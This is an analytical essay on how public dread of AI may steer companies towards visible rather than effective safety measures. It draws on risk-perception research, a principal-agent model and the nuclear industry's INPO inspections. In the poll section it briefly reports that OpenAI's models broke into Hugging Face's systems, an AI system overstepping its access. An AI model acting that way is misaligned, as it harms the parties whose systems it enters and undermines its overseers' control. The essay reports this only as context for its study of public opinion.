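# How public dread shapes which safety measures AI companies adopt

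## What public dread is and how much of it AI attracts

Public dread is people's fear of hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. A hazard can be greatly dreaded even if it causes few deaths. Psychologists began to measure dread in the 1970s. Nuclear power became a standard example because many lay people ranked it as the most dangerous technology, while specialists thought it much safer.

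Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises some of the same fears. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors sell systems that worry a large share of the public, and they have commercial reasons to calm people. Some of the safety measures they could adopt, such as parental controls and published safety policies, are visible, meaning that outsiders can notice and understand them without special access. Others are hidden, because outsiders cannot easily judge how well a company guards its servers or how carefully it tests a model before release. A measure's visibility is a poor guide to its effectiveness. If fear pushes companies towards visible measures, the effect will depend on what kind of fear AI arouses and how strong it is.

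### How psychologists measure dread

Researchers call the method the psychometric paradigm. It grew out of a debate about how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to answer that question, reasoning that the trade-offs a society already makes between risk and benefit reveal what it accepts. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues asked people directly instead. Their study, published in 1978, had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the existing risks were unacceptably high.

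The procedure starts with a list of hazards broad enough to include handguns, vaccinations, motorcycles and nuclear power. Respondents first judge how risky each one is overall. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe how they did this. Each respondent gave the least risky item a rating of 10 and scaled the others against it, so that a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Respondents then rated every hazard on nine further scales:

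- Do people run the risk voluntarily?
- Does it kill at once or after a delay?
- Do the people exposed to it know about the risk?
- Does science understand it?
- Can the exposed person control it?
- Is it new or old?
- Does it kill people one at a time or in large numbers at once?
- Can people think about it calmly, or does it fill them with dread?
- How fatal are its consequences?

Averaging the answers leaves nine numbers for each hazard. Many of these numbers rise and fall together. Risks that people run voluntarily, for instance, also tend to strike them as well known and controllable. Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace the nine scales with a few underlying dimensions. In the version these researchers used, principal components analysis, the analyst looks for a weighted sum

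score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

in which x₁ to x₉ are a hazard's average ratings, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₉ are weights of a fixed total size. The analyst picks the weights that spread the hazards as far apart as possible. A second sum, uncorrelated with the first, then captures as much as it can of the remaining variation, and so on. The analyst usually rotates the results so that each scale counts heavily towards one dimension and only lightly towards the others. Choosing names for the dimensions is a matter of judgment, because the arithmetic yields only weights.

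Two dimensions were enough to represent the nine scales. Researchers named one dread, and it runs from hazards that seem controllable, limited and voluntary to those that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed. They named the other unknown risk, and a hazard scores high on it if it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. In this literature, "dread" can therefore refer to a single scale or to a dimension built from several. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought the approach to readers of *Science* and argued that well-intended safety policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about risk.

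### Nuclear power in the eyes of the public and of experts

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how three lay groups and a group of risk experts judged the risks of 30 items. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while Active Club members ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power much less risky than any of the lay groups did, but they judged surgery, X-rays, swimming and electric power riskier.

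Experts and lay people differed partly because they meant different things by risk. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Expert ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing, while lay ratings followed them only moderately. The researchers also asked how many people would die in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000.

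The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the coming year. That works out to less than 0.002 expected deaths a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lay respondents, because "prompt" deaths exclude people who die later from radiation, and respondents thought of nuclear power as a hazard that kills after a delay. But at those odds, no plausible correction for later deaths would produce a large annual toll, and the respondents were plainly giving weight to something other than average yearly deaths.

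Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine scales, while respondents rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Across all 30 items, ratings of dread and lethality, together with respondents' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of the League members and the students almost perfectly.

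The experts' average ratings on the nine scales were similar to everyone else's. They too saw nuclear power as catastrophic and dreaded, but none of the nine characteristics was related to how risky they judged a hazard to be. A company may fail to win people over with statistics, because a lay person can accept the expert's figure for annual deaths and still object to a risk that nobody asked them about and that could kill thousands at once.

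### Objections to the model

The best-known critic, Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics, argued in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) that the model explains only about 20 per cent of the variance in perceived risk and owes its apparent power to a "statistical illusion" created by averaging. If half of a group rates nuclear power at 10 and the other half at 90, the average is 50, and a model that predicts 50 looks perfect although it matches nobody's rating. In a representative Swedish sample, Sjöberg explained well over 60 per cent of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste using people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and the specific risk they had in mind.

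Ten years later, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg added that novelty matters little and that researchers had measured dread badly. Most of the scales behind the dread dimension concern consequences, such as how many people die and how surely, and only one concerns a feeling. People may therefore give a hazard a high dread score because they think it is severe, without feeling strong emotion. Sjöberg also disputed the idea that experts are detached, arguing that they perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

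Defenders of the model can partly answer the point about averages. Earlier studies that stopped averaging had usually also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the two changes, and found that each lowered the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reported that the classic factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had assumed.

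The objection matters most when the question is why one neighbour fears nuclear waste and another does not, because dread scores do little to explain such differences. Companies and regulators more often want to know which hazards alarm the public as a whole, and averages suit that purpose. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, a data set they call the Basel Risk Norms. The nine classic scales accounted for 81.8 per cent of the variance in the average risk ratings.

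The same data gave less support to the split into two dimensions. Two components explained almost 80 per cent of the variation in the nine scales, but the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component matched dread well and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Several scales that should belong to unknown risk, including novelty, were tied at least as closely to the first component as to the second.

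*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), from the State University of New York at Buffalo, examines how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread went together in all four cases. Lack of control and involuntary exposure did not reliably join them, and in two cases formed a separate third factor. Both are part of the usual definition of dread, and both are prominent in worries about AI. A person may feel that they have no control over AI and never agreed to it, yet not expect a catastrophe.

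### How people rate the risks of AI

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items in the Basel Risk Norms, so it has ratings on the same nine scales as nuclear power and vaccination. But a single rating is a limited measure, because the term covers both medical diagnosis and human extinction. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) split the subject into 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value.

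On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated AI's risk at 34.7 on average and its benefit at −5.2, while experts rated them at 19.3 and 15.3. Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly each group's ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall value it placed on AI. The weights were −0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit among the public, and −0.195 and 0.623 among experts. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts. The groups differed mostly in how much weight they gave risk. This resembles the old finding on nuclear power in a milder form, and Brauner and colleagues describe the effects as generally small.

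The individual scenarios are more revealing than the averages:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| knows everything about me | 43.8 | 34.6 | 60.8 | 74.4 |
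| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| independently drives automobiles | 68.9 | 60.2 | 36.1 | −11.1 |

The public and the experts disagree most about whether the catastrophic scenarios will happen. Lay respondents thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI, and the experts thought the opposite. Yet the public rated surveillance a higher personal risk than the destruction of humanity, and the experts were just as worried about surveillance. The expert figures call for some caution because the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, which gives only about 25 expert ratings per scenario.

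None of this measures dread as the psychometric paradigm defines it. Brauner and colleagues did not ask whether the scenarios felt involuntary or whether people could think about them calmly. Their results also fit Sjöberg's alternative account, in which a person's general attitude to a technology influences all their answers about it. Among the public, people who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was much weaker among the experts (−0.30).

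In experiments in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people different headlines about AI. Some were about catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about benefits. According to the University of Zurich's 2025 summary of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but job losses, biased decisions and other present problems still worried them much more.

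*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking, obtained using a different method. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, came last, behind those about mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction.

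The authors work for campaigning and advocacy organisations and wanted to know what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is different from what frightens them. One of their explanations for the weak result is that people avoid reminders of death. If so, a message about extinction could fail because it frightens people, and it could score low even among people who feel a good deal of dread.

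### The polls of September 2026

Less than a year later, American pollsters reported widespread worry about the theme that had come last. Their surveys followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared for humanity's survival, and OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that most wanted development slowed but not stopped. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

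The contrast with the message test is smaller than it looks. The message test made people choose, whereas Quinnipiac asked about human survival on its own, and a respondent can be concerned about many things at once. When Quinnipiac also made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing it. Part of the difference may still reflect a real change in opinion after the summer's news, but the trend figures give only weak support for one. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53 per cent, had barely moved since Quinnipiac's poll in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in which 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was three points higher than a month earlier,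 a rise no larger than the survey's margin of error.

These polls cannot establish how much dread AI attracts in the technical sense, because dread is measured relative to other hazards and the pollsters didn't ask the same people about nuclear power, pesticides or cars. The word "concerned" also combines things that the nine scales measure separately. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) reports a small survey of people just before and just after the 1986 reactor accident. Their dread of nuclear power and their sense of knowing about its risks rose, while their ratings of its severity fell. A single question about concern could not have separated these changes. The same comparison is possible for the Hugging Face break-in only if researchers happened to survey people on the same scales beforehand.

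The polls also cannot show that the public fears AI more than it should. With nuclear power, researchers could compare lay judgments with technical estimates of deaths. No such agreed estimate exists for AI's worst outcomes, and experts disagree about the odds. A person who tells a pollster they are very concerned about human survival may be overestimating a remote danger or responding sensibly to a real one.

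Polls are better evidence of what people want done and whom they trust to do it, and on these questions the answers were lopsided. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73 per cent thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep its lead over other countries. Fifty-five per cent thought slower development would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. Ninety-one per cent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent said they should not.

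## Why a frightened public might push a company towards visible measures

When most people think that AI companies have done too little to prevent harm, a company can gain by showing that it is doing more. But people can give it credit only for what they notice, and outsiders have no way to judge a good deal of safety work. Two economists modeled this problem to explain how employers pay their staff.

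### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers whose workers have several tasks, or one task with several sides. In their opening example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to drill the basic skills in the tests. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests miss. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention towards whatever the employer measures.

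Suppose that an employer can measure task 1, with some error, but cannot measure task 2 at all. As long as the worker still does some of each, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the error in the measurement.

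The sign of C₁₂ matters most. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the same hours, and the best bonus for the measured task shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and can even fall below zero. If C₁₂ is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, so the bonus helps both. Visible and hidden safety work may sometimes be related in this way, as when a company that promises to publish test results first has to run the tests.

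In an extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a building contractor who can divide attention freely between finishing on time and working with care. The homeowner can measure only the first. A job done without care is worthless, and any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to neglect care entirely. A contractor on a fixed wage has no reason to favour speed and will do a reasonable amount of both.

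The public is in a weaker position than the homeowner, who writes the contract and can leave the bonus out. The reward for visible safety work comes from customers, voters and journalists reacting separately to what they notice, and they have no way of agreeing to stop.

### A worked example

The numbers below are only an illustration and describe no real company. A firm has a safety budget of 100 units and divides it between visible work, v, and hidden work, h:

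harm avoided = √v + 3√h

firm's payoff = s(√v + 3√h) + R√v

The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. The 3 means that hidden work prevents three times as much harm as visible work for the same spending. The firm's share of the harm, s, covers lawsuits, lost business and anything else that makes the firm suffer when others do. It starts at 1, and a higher s means the firm suffers more from the same harm. R is the reputational reward for visible work.

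The firm does best when one more unit would add as much to its payoff on either side. That happens when h/v = (3s/(s + R))², which gives these results:

| Case | Visible work | Hidden work | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational reward (s = 1, R = 0) | 10 | 90 | 31.6 |
| Reward for visible work (s = 1, R = 5) | 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| Same reward, budget doubled to 200 | 160 | 40 | 31.6 |
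| Same reward, original budget, larger share of the harm (s = 5, R = 5) | 31 | 69 | 30.5 |

Without a reputational reward, the firm prefers the split between visible and hidden work that avoids the most harm. A reward of 5 raises spending on visible work eightfold. The harm avoided by visible work then rises from 3.2 to 8.9 units, but the harm avoided by hidden work falls from 28.5 to 13.4.

Public dread might also persuade the firm to spend more on safety overall. But harm avoided grows with the square root of the budget, so dread leaves the public better off only if it more than doubles spending. Making the firm bear more of the harm, for example through stricter liability, changes how it divides the budget between visible and hidden work. When s rises to 5, the firm moves most of the money back to hidden work.

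The result depends heavily on which kind of work is more effective. If the 3 applied to visible work instead, the same reward would reduce the harm avoided only from 31.6 to 31.0, because the firm would spend 90 units on visible work even without the reward. The reward moves money towards visible work whether or not that work is effective, so the damage depends on how much harm the money would have prevented elsewhere.

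As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest, and pay bonuses mainly to the first. A company could similarly fix the budget for safety work the public can't see in advance, and prevent the people who manage its reputation from diverting the money. That helps only if the executives who set the budget don't also favor visible measures for the sake of the company's reputation.

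### Measures for show

Visible work does some good in the worked example, but a company may also adopt a policy or structure for show while daily practice stays the same. This is known as symbolic compliance. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why it can be a sensible way for an organisation to survive. Society comes to expect certain offices, professions and procedures of any serious organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources and helps fend off accusations of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

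The expected procedures often fit the work badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would work less well, and one that openly dropped them would lose support. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid both problems by "decoupling", or keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the job in their own way. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals pay little attention to their cure rates.

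This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations often believe in what they are doing and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Their paper sets out propositions and illustrates them mostly with schools, hospitals and public agencies, so it explains how symbolic compliance can arise but not how common it is.

Critics of AI companies make a harsher charge of safety-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. The essay *Beware safety-washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is untrue. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, use the word "safety" for other qualities that people like, such as politeness or lack of bias, or set up a safety team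 to show journalists without giving it much power. The essay warns that people who are misled may work for or invest in a harmful company, and that a company already credited with being safe has less reason to work on safety. It offers no evidence about how often AI companies do any of this.

One reply to both criticisms is that outsiders can check a visible measure. Meyer and Rowan themselves note that customers and governments can inspect every car a car maker produces, and the law can act against a bad one, whereas a school's graduates are much harder to discredit. If a company publishes a rule about when it will delay a release, reporters and former employees can later point out that it broke the rule, which is harder to do if the company never published one. The reply is weaker for AI than for cars, because a published policy is much easier to read than to verify, and Meyer and Rowan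 list research and development among the activities whose results are difficult to appraise.

Outsiders also learn more about a company from measures that are hard to adopt than from easy ones. A careless company can write a page of principles as easily as a careful one, but it will be more reluctant to let independent testers examine its products and publish what they find, because they are likely to find more problems. Agreeing to such tests is a credible signal that the company takes safety seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company has chosen the right measure, since a firm can sincerely spend a great deal on something that prevents little harm.

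### Problems that leaders can understand

Visible safety successes might also lead a company to release its systems sooner. In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, divided safety problems according to whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. If leaders can see that an AI system has an unsolved problem, they are unlikely to release it. If the problem is obscure, or falls into a common blind spot, they may well release the system anyway. Solving a problem that leaders understand removes a reason to wait, which leaves researchers less time to solve the obscure ones. Wei Dai concluded that such work may do little to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe and could even increase it, whereas explaining an obscure problem to leaders would be almost as good as solving it.

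The argument is about what a company's leaders understand, whereas a measure counts as visible if outsiders understand it. A chief executive may know that the company's servers are easy to break into when its customers don't. But if public alarm helps delay a release, a measure that calms the public could bring the release forward in the same way.

This argument's weakest point is its assumption that leaders will delay a release until the problems they understand are solved. Competition can push a company to release a system with a widely understood flaw, and buyers may not mind. In July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders would go ahead anyway, solving the problems they understand does not bring the release forward, and it prevents some harm. Researchers may also need to solve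 those problems first, because the skills they gain on current models could help them with the more obscure problems of later ones.

### Do visible measures calm people?

A company gains less from visible measures if they don't reassure anyone. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) blamed conflicts over risk on distrust rather than public ignorance, and argued that technological and social changes systematically destroy trust. In Slovic's research on nuclear energy, bad news affected people's trust much more than good news did. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

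*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also reports two surveys in which people's responses to news about the nuclear industry or the food supply depended partly on their existing trust. A new safety measure is good news, so it should raise trust only slightly, and least among people who already distrust the company. Most of the American public already distrusts AI companies. An accident can lower trust far more than a new measure raises it. A company that took these findings seriously would therefore have a reputational reason to fund hidden work that prevents accidents, which means a higher s in the worked example.

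More direct evidence comes from experiments on how people perceive the risks of mobile phones and their masts, which emit radio-frequency electromagnetic fields. Scientists have not established that these fields harm health at permitted levels, but many governments have taken precautions, partly to calm public fears. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions have that effect. They gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text saying that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Some participants also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or adopting Switzerland's limits, which are ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

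The participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale. Whichever precaution they had read about, they felt more threatened on average than those who had read about none. The difference for keeping exposure low narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, with 84 people, some participants read that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. They had less trust than the others that public health was protected, but did not feel significantly more threatened. Wiedemann and Schütz suggested that people treat a precaution as a sign that the danger may be real. They conceded that the effects were small, but pointed out that policymakers had hoped for the opposite effect.

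Readers may have been reacting partly to an apparent contradiction in the wording. Two of the three precautions in the first experiment began with "nevertheless", right after the assurance that the limits were adequate.

Larger studies found weaker effects. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with 3,902 university students in nine countries. They found only partial support for the idea that precautions raise concern, and none for the idea that precautions lower it. In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the available experiments. They estimated that information about precautions raises perceived risk by about a sixth of a standard deviation for both phones and masts, an effect that is easy to miss in any one person.

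Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, avoided relying on students by surveying 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece. One group read basic information. Another also read how to reduce exposure from their own phones, and a third read all this together with an explanation that precaution applies where no risk has been proved. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

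| Rating | Basic information | With simple advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if people take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if people take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Sense of being able to protect oneself | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Simple advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust, but it made people see phones as more dangerous for anyone who ignored it and feel more able to protect themselves. The researchers had expected that adding the explanation would calm people, but it left them significantly more worried than those who had read only the basic text. Participants found the texts with advice more consistent than the basic one, which counts against the idea that precautions alarm people by seeming to contradict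 official assurances. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, another study in the same two countries, found that advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

A Swiss field experiment tested the effect of information without any new precaution. In November 2019, Frey (2021, *Risikowahrnehmung «5G»*) surveyed 2,919 people about 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, and 65 per cent thought it more risky than not. The government then published an expert report on mobile phones and radiation. Frey mailed one randomly chosen group a summary of the report, another a press release about it and a third a list of its key points, and sent a fourth group nothing.

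When 839 of the participants answered again early in 2020, most of those who had received a letter knew about the report and most of the others did not. Yet the groups rated 5G about equally risky. Many individuals had changed their minds, but in both directions. People whose dread had grown tended to see more risk than before, and people whose trust in the authorities had grown tended to see less, though both links were weak. In the University of Basel's *Risky or not?* (2021), Frey says that the intervention was deliberately subtle and that a campaign could be more pointed.

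Across these experiments, telling people about precautions alarmed them slightly or made little difference, and never clearly reassured them. These results may not carry over to AI, because the participants read a few paragraphs about measures that authorities had taken or recommended, whereas parents may use a company's parental controls every day. Many participants may also have given phone masts little thought before the study. A precaution can alert such people to a danger, but it is less likely to do so for Americans who already worry about AI.

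Companies may still favour visible measures that calm nobody. Their managers may share the policymakers' belief that precautions reassure people. Companies also have to satisfy legislators, business customers and courts, who may want proof of diligence however the public feels. Meyer and Rowan's theory requires only an audience that wants such proof. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that visible measures reassure the public than to doubt that companies have an incentive to try.

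### Four questions to ask of each case

If the incentive works as the model suggests, public fear should lead a company to spend on something people can see while more useful hidden work goes short. Four questions help to tell whether that happened in a particular case:

1. What prompted the measure? Fear is one possibility, but a new law, a lawsuit or an engineer's warning could have led to the same decision. Timing rarely settles the matter, because an accident that frightens the public also teaches engineers something.
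2. Who could see it? A measure may be obvious to a regulator or a large customer and hidden from everyone else, and a company that wants to impress one audience may choose differently from a company that wants to impress another.
3. What did it do to harm? Evidence that people felt safer cannot answer this. The best evidence compares accidents, injuries or successful attacks with what would have happened otherwise, and for rare disasters such a comparison may be impossible.
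4. What was left undone? A visible measure diverts effort only if the company would otherwise have spent the money or attention on something better. If the whole safety budget grew, it may have displaced nothing. Outsiders often learn what a company neglected only when an accident, a leak or an official inquiry brings it to light.

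## Secret inspections in nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Many Americans already dreaded nuclear power when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened them further. The companies that ran the reactors responded by inspecting one another's plants and keeping the results secret. They put a great deal of effort into work the public couldn't see, largely because an accident at one company could ruin the others.

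### What prompted the inspections

On 28 March 1979, part of the radioactive core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The state's governor advised nearby pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

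Better communication between companies might have prevented the accident. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, writes that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and saved the reactor, but the news did not reach other plants. The operators at Three Mile Island did not realise that they only had to isolate a stuck-open safety valve.

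A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Fear had given the utilities a strong motive to change. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, concluded that neither the public nor the government would let nuclear plants operate if they had many accidents. A utility that ran its reactors perfectly could still lose its business because of a careless company in another state. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is named for this predicament and attributes the industry's change of behaviour to it.

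### Who could see the results

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant. In 2011, about a third of a typical team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant had dealt with earlier problems. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

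INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities into a private room and showed them the grades for every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO named only the plants with the top grade. It also shared useful lessons with other plants through a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

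The results were therefore hidden from the public but available to people who could judge and act on them. The NRC's inspectors could read the reports at the plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer through which the utilities cover damage to their own sites, received the reports, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors. By 2011 the insurer could only look at the ratings in INPO's office, but it charged highly rated plants lower premiums.

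The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure their sites against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited now sells that cover. So although INPO membership is formally voluntary, a utility that left could struggle to keep its plants running.

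INPO needed several years to gain this much power. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives then gave it more authority. The decisive case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where from December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO's repeated warnings helped bring about an NRC order to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's willingness to go that far suggests that it did not exist only for show.

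### What the inspections did to harm

The industry's safety record improved greatly. The figures below come from *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

| Measure | 1980 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant, per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | almost 0 |
| Collective radiation exposure per boiling water reactor (man-rem) | 859 | 184 |
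| Collective radiation exposure per pressurised water reactor (man-rem) | 417 | 124 |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 54% | 70% |

An unplanned shutdown is a useful warning sign because it means something has gone wrong and the safety systems have had to respond. But the shutdown figures are medians, and a median of zero can hide many shutdowns at the worse plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) also gives the total for all reactors, which was 285 in 1988 and still about 90 in 2000 before it fell to roughly a sixth of its 1988 level. It also cites NRC risk models in which better performance cut the estimated risk at a range of representative plants by a factor of three to seven.

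These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every US nuclear utility joined and there are no uninspected plants to compare. The Nuclear Energy Institute said in 1998 that success was "partly" due to INPO, and in 2020 it also credited the utilities, the NRC and rules that direct attention to the largest risks.

INPO's inspections replaced some federal inspections as well as adding new ones. A special NRC team examined how plants were managed, and the NRC increased these inspections from three in 1979 to ten in 1981. In 1982 it cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar ones, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. At Peach Bottom, INPO supplied much of the evidence and pressure, but the NRC ordered the shutdown.

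### Paying for another company's accident

Utilities also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, each site carries private insurance for harm to the public, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a cap of about $158 million each. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the charge in millions of dollars is

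charge per reactor = (damage − 500) / 95, up to a maximum of 158

An accident that did $5.25 billion of damage would cost reactor owners $50 million for each reactor they owned. A company with ten reactors would owe $500 million even if all ten were faultless.

Sharing the bill gives every utility a reason to check on the others, but it also weakens each utility's reason to be careful, because the company that causes an accident pays only a small part of the excess. Mutual inspection makes up for some of that lost caution. Utilities also pool losses through the mutual insurer, which creates the same need to monitor each other.

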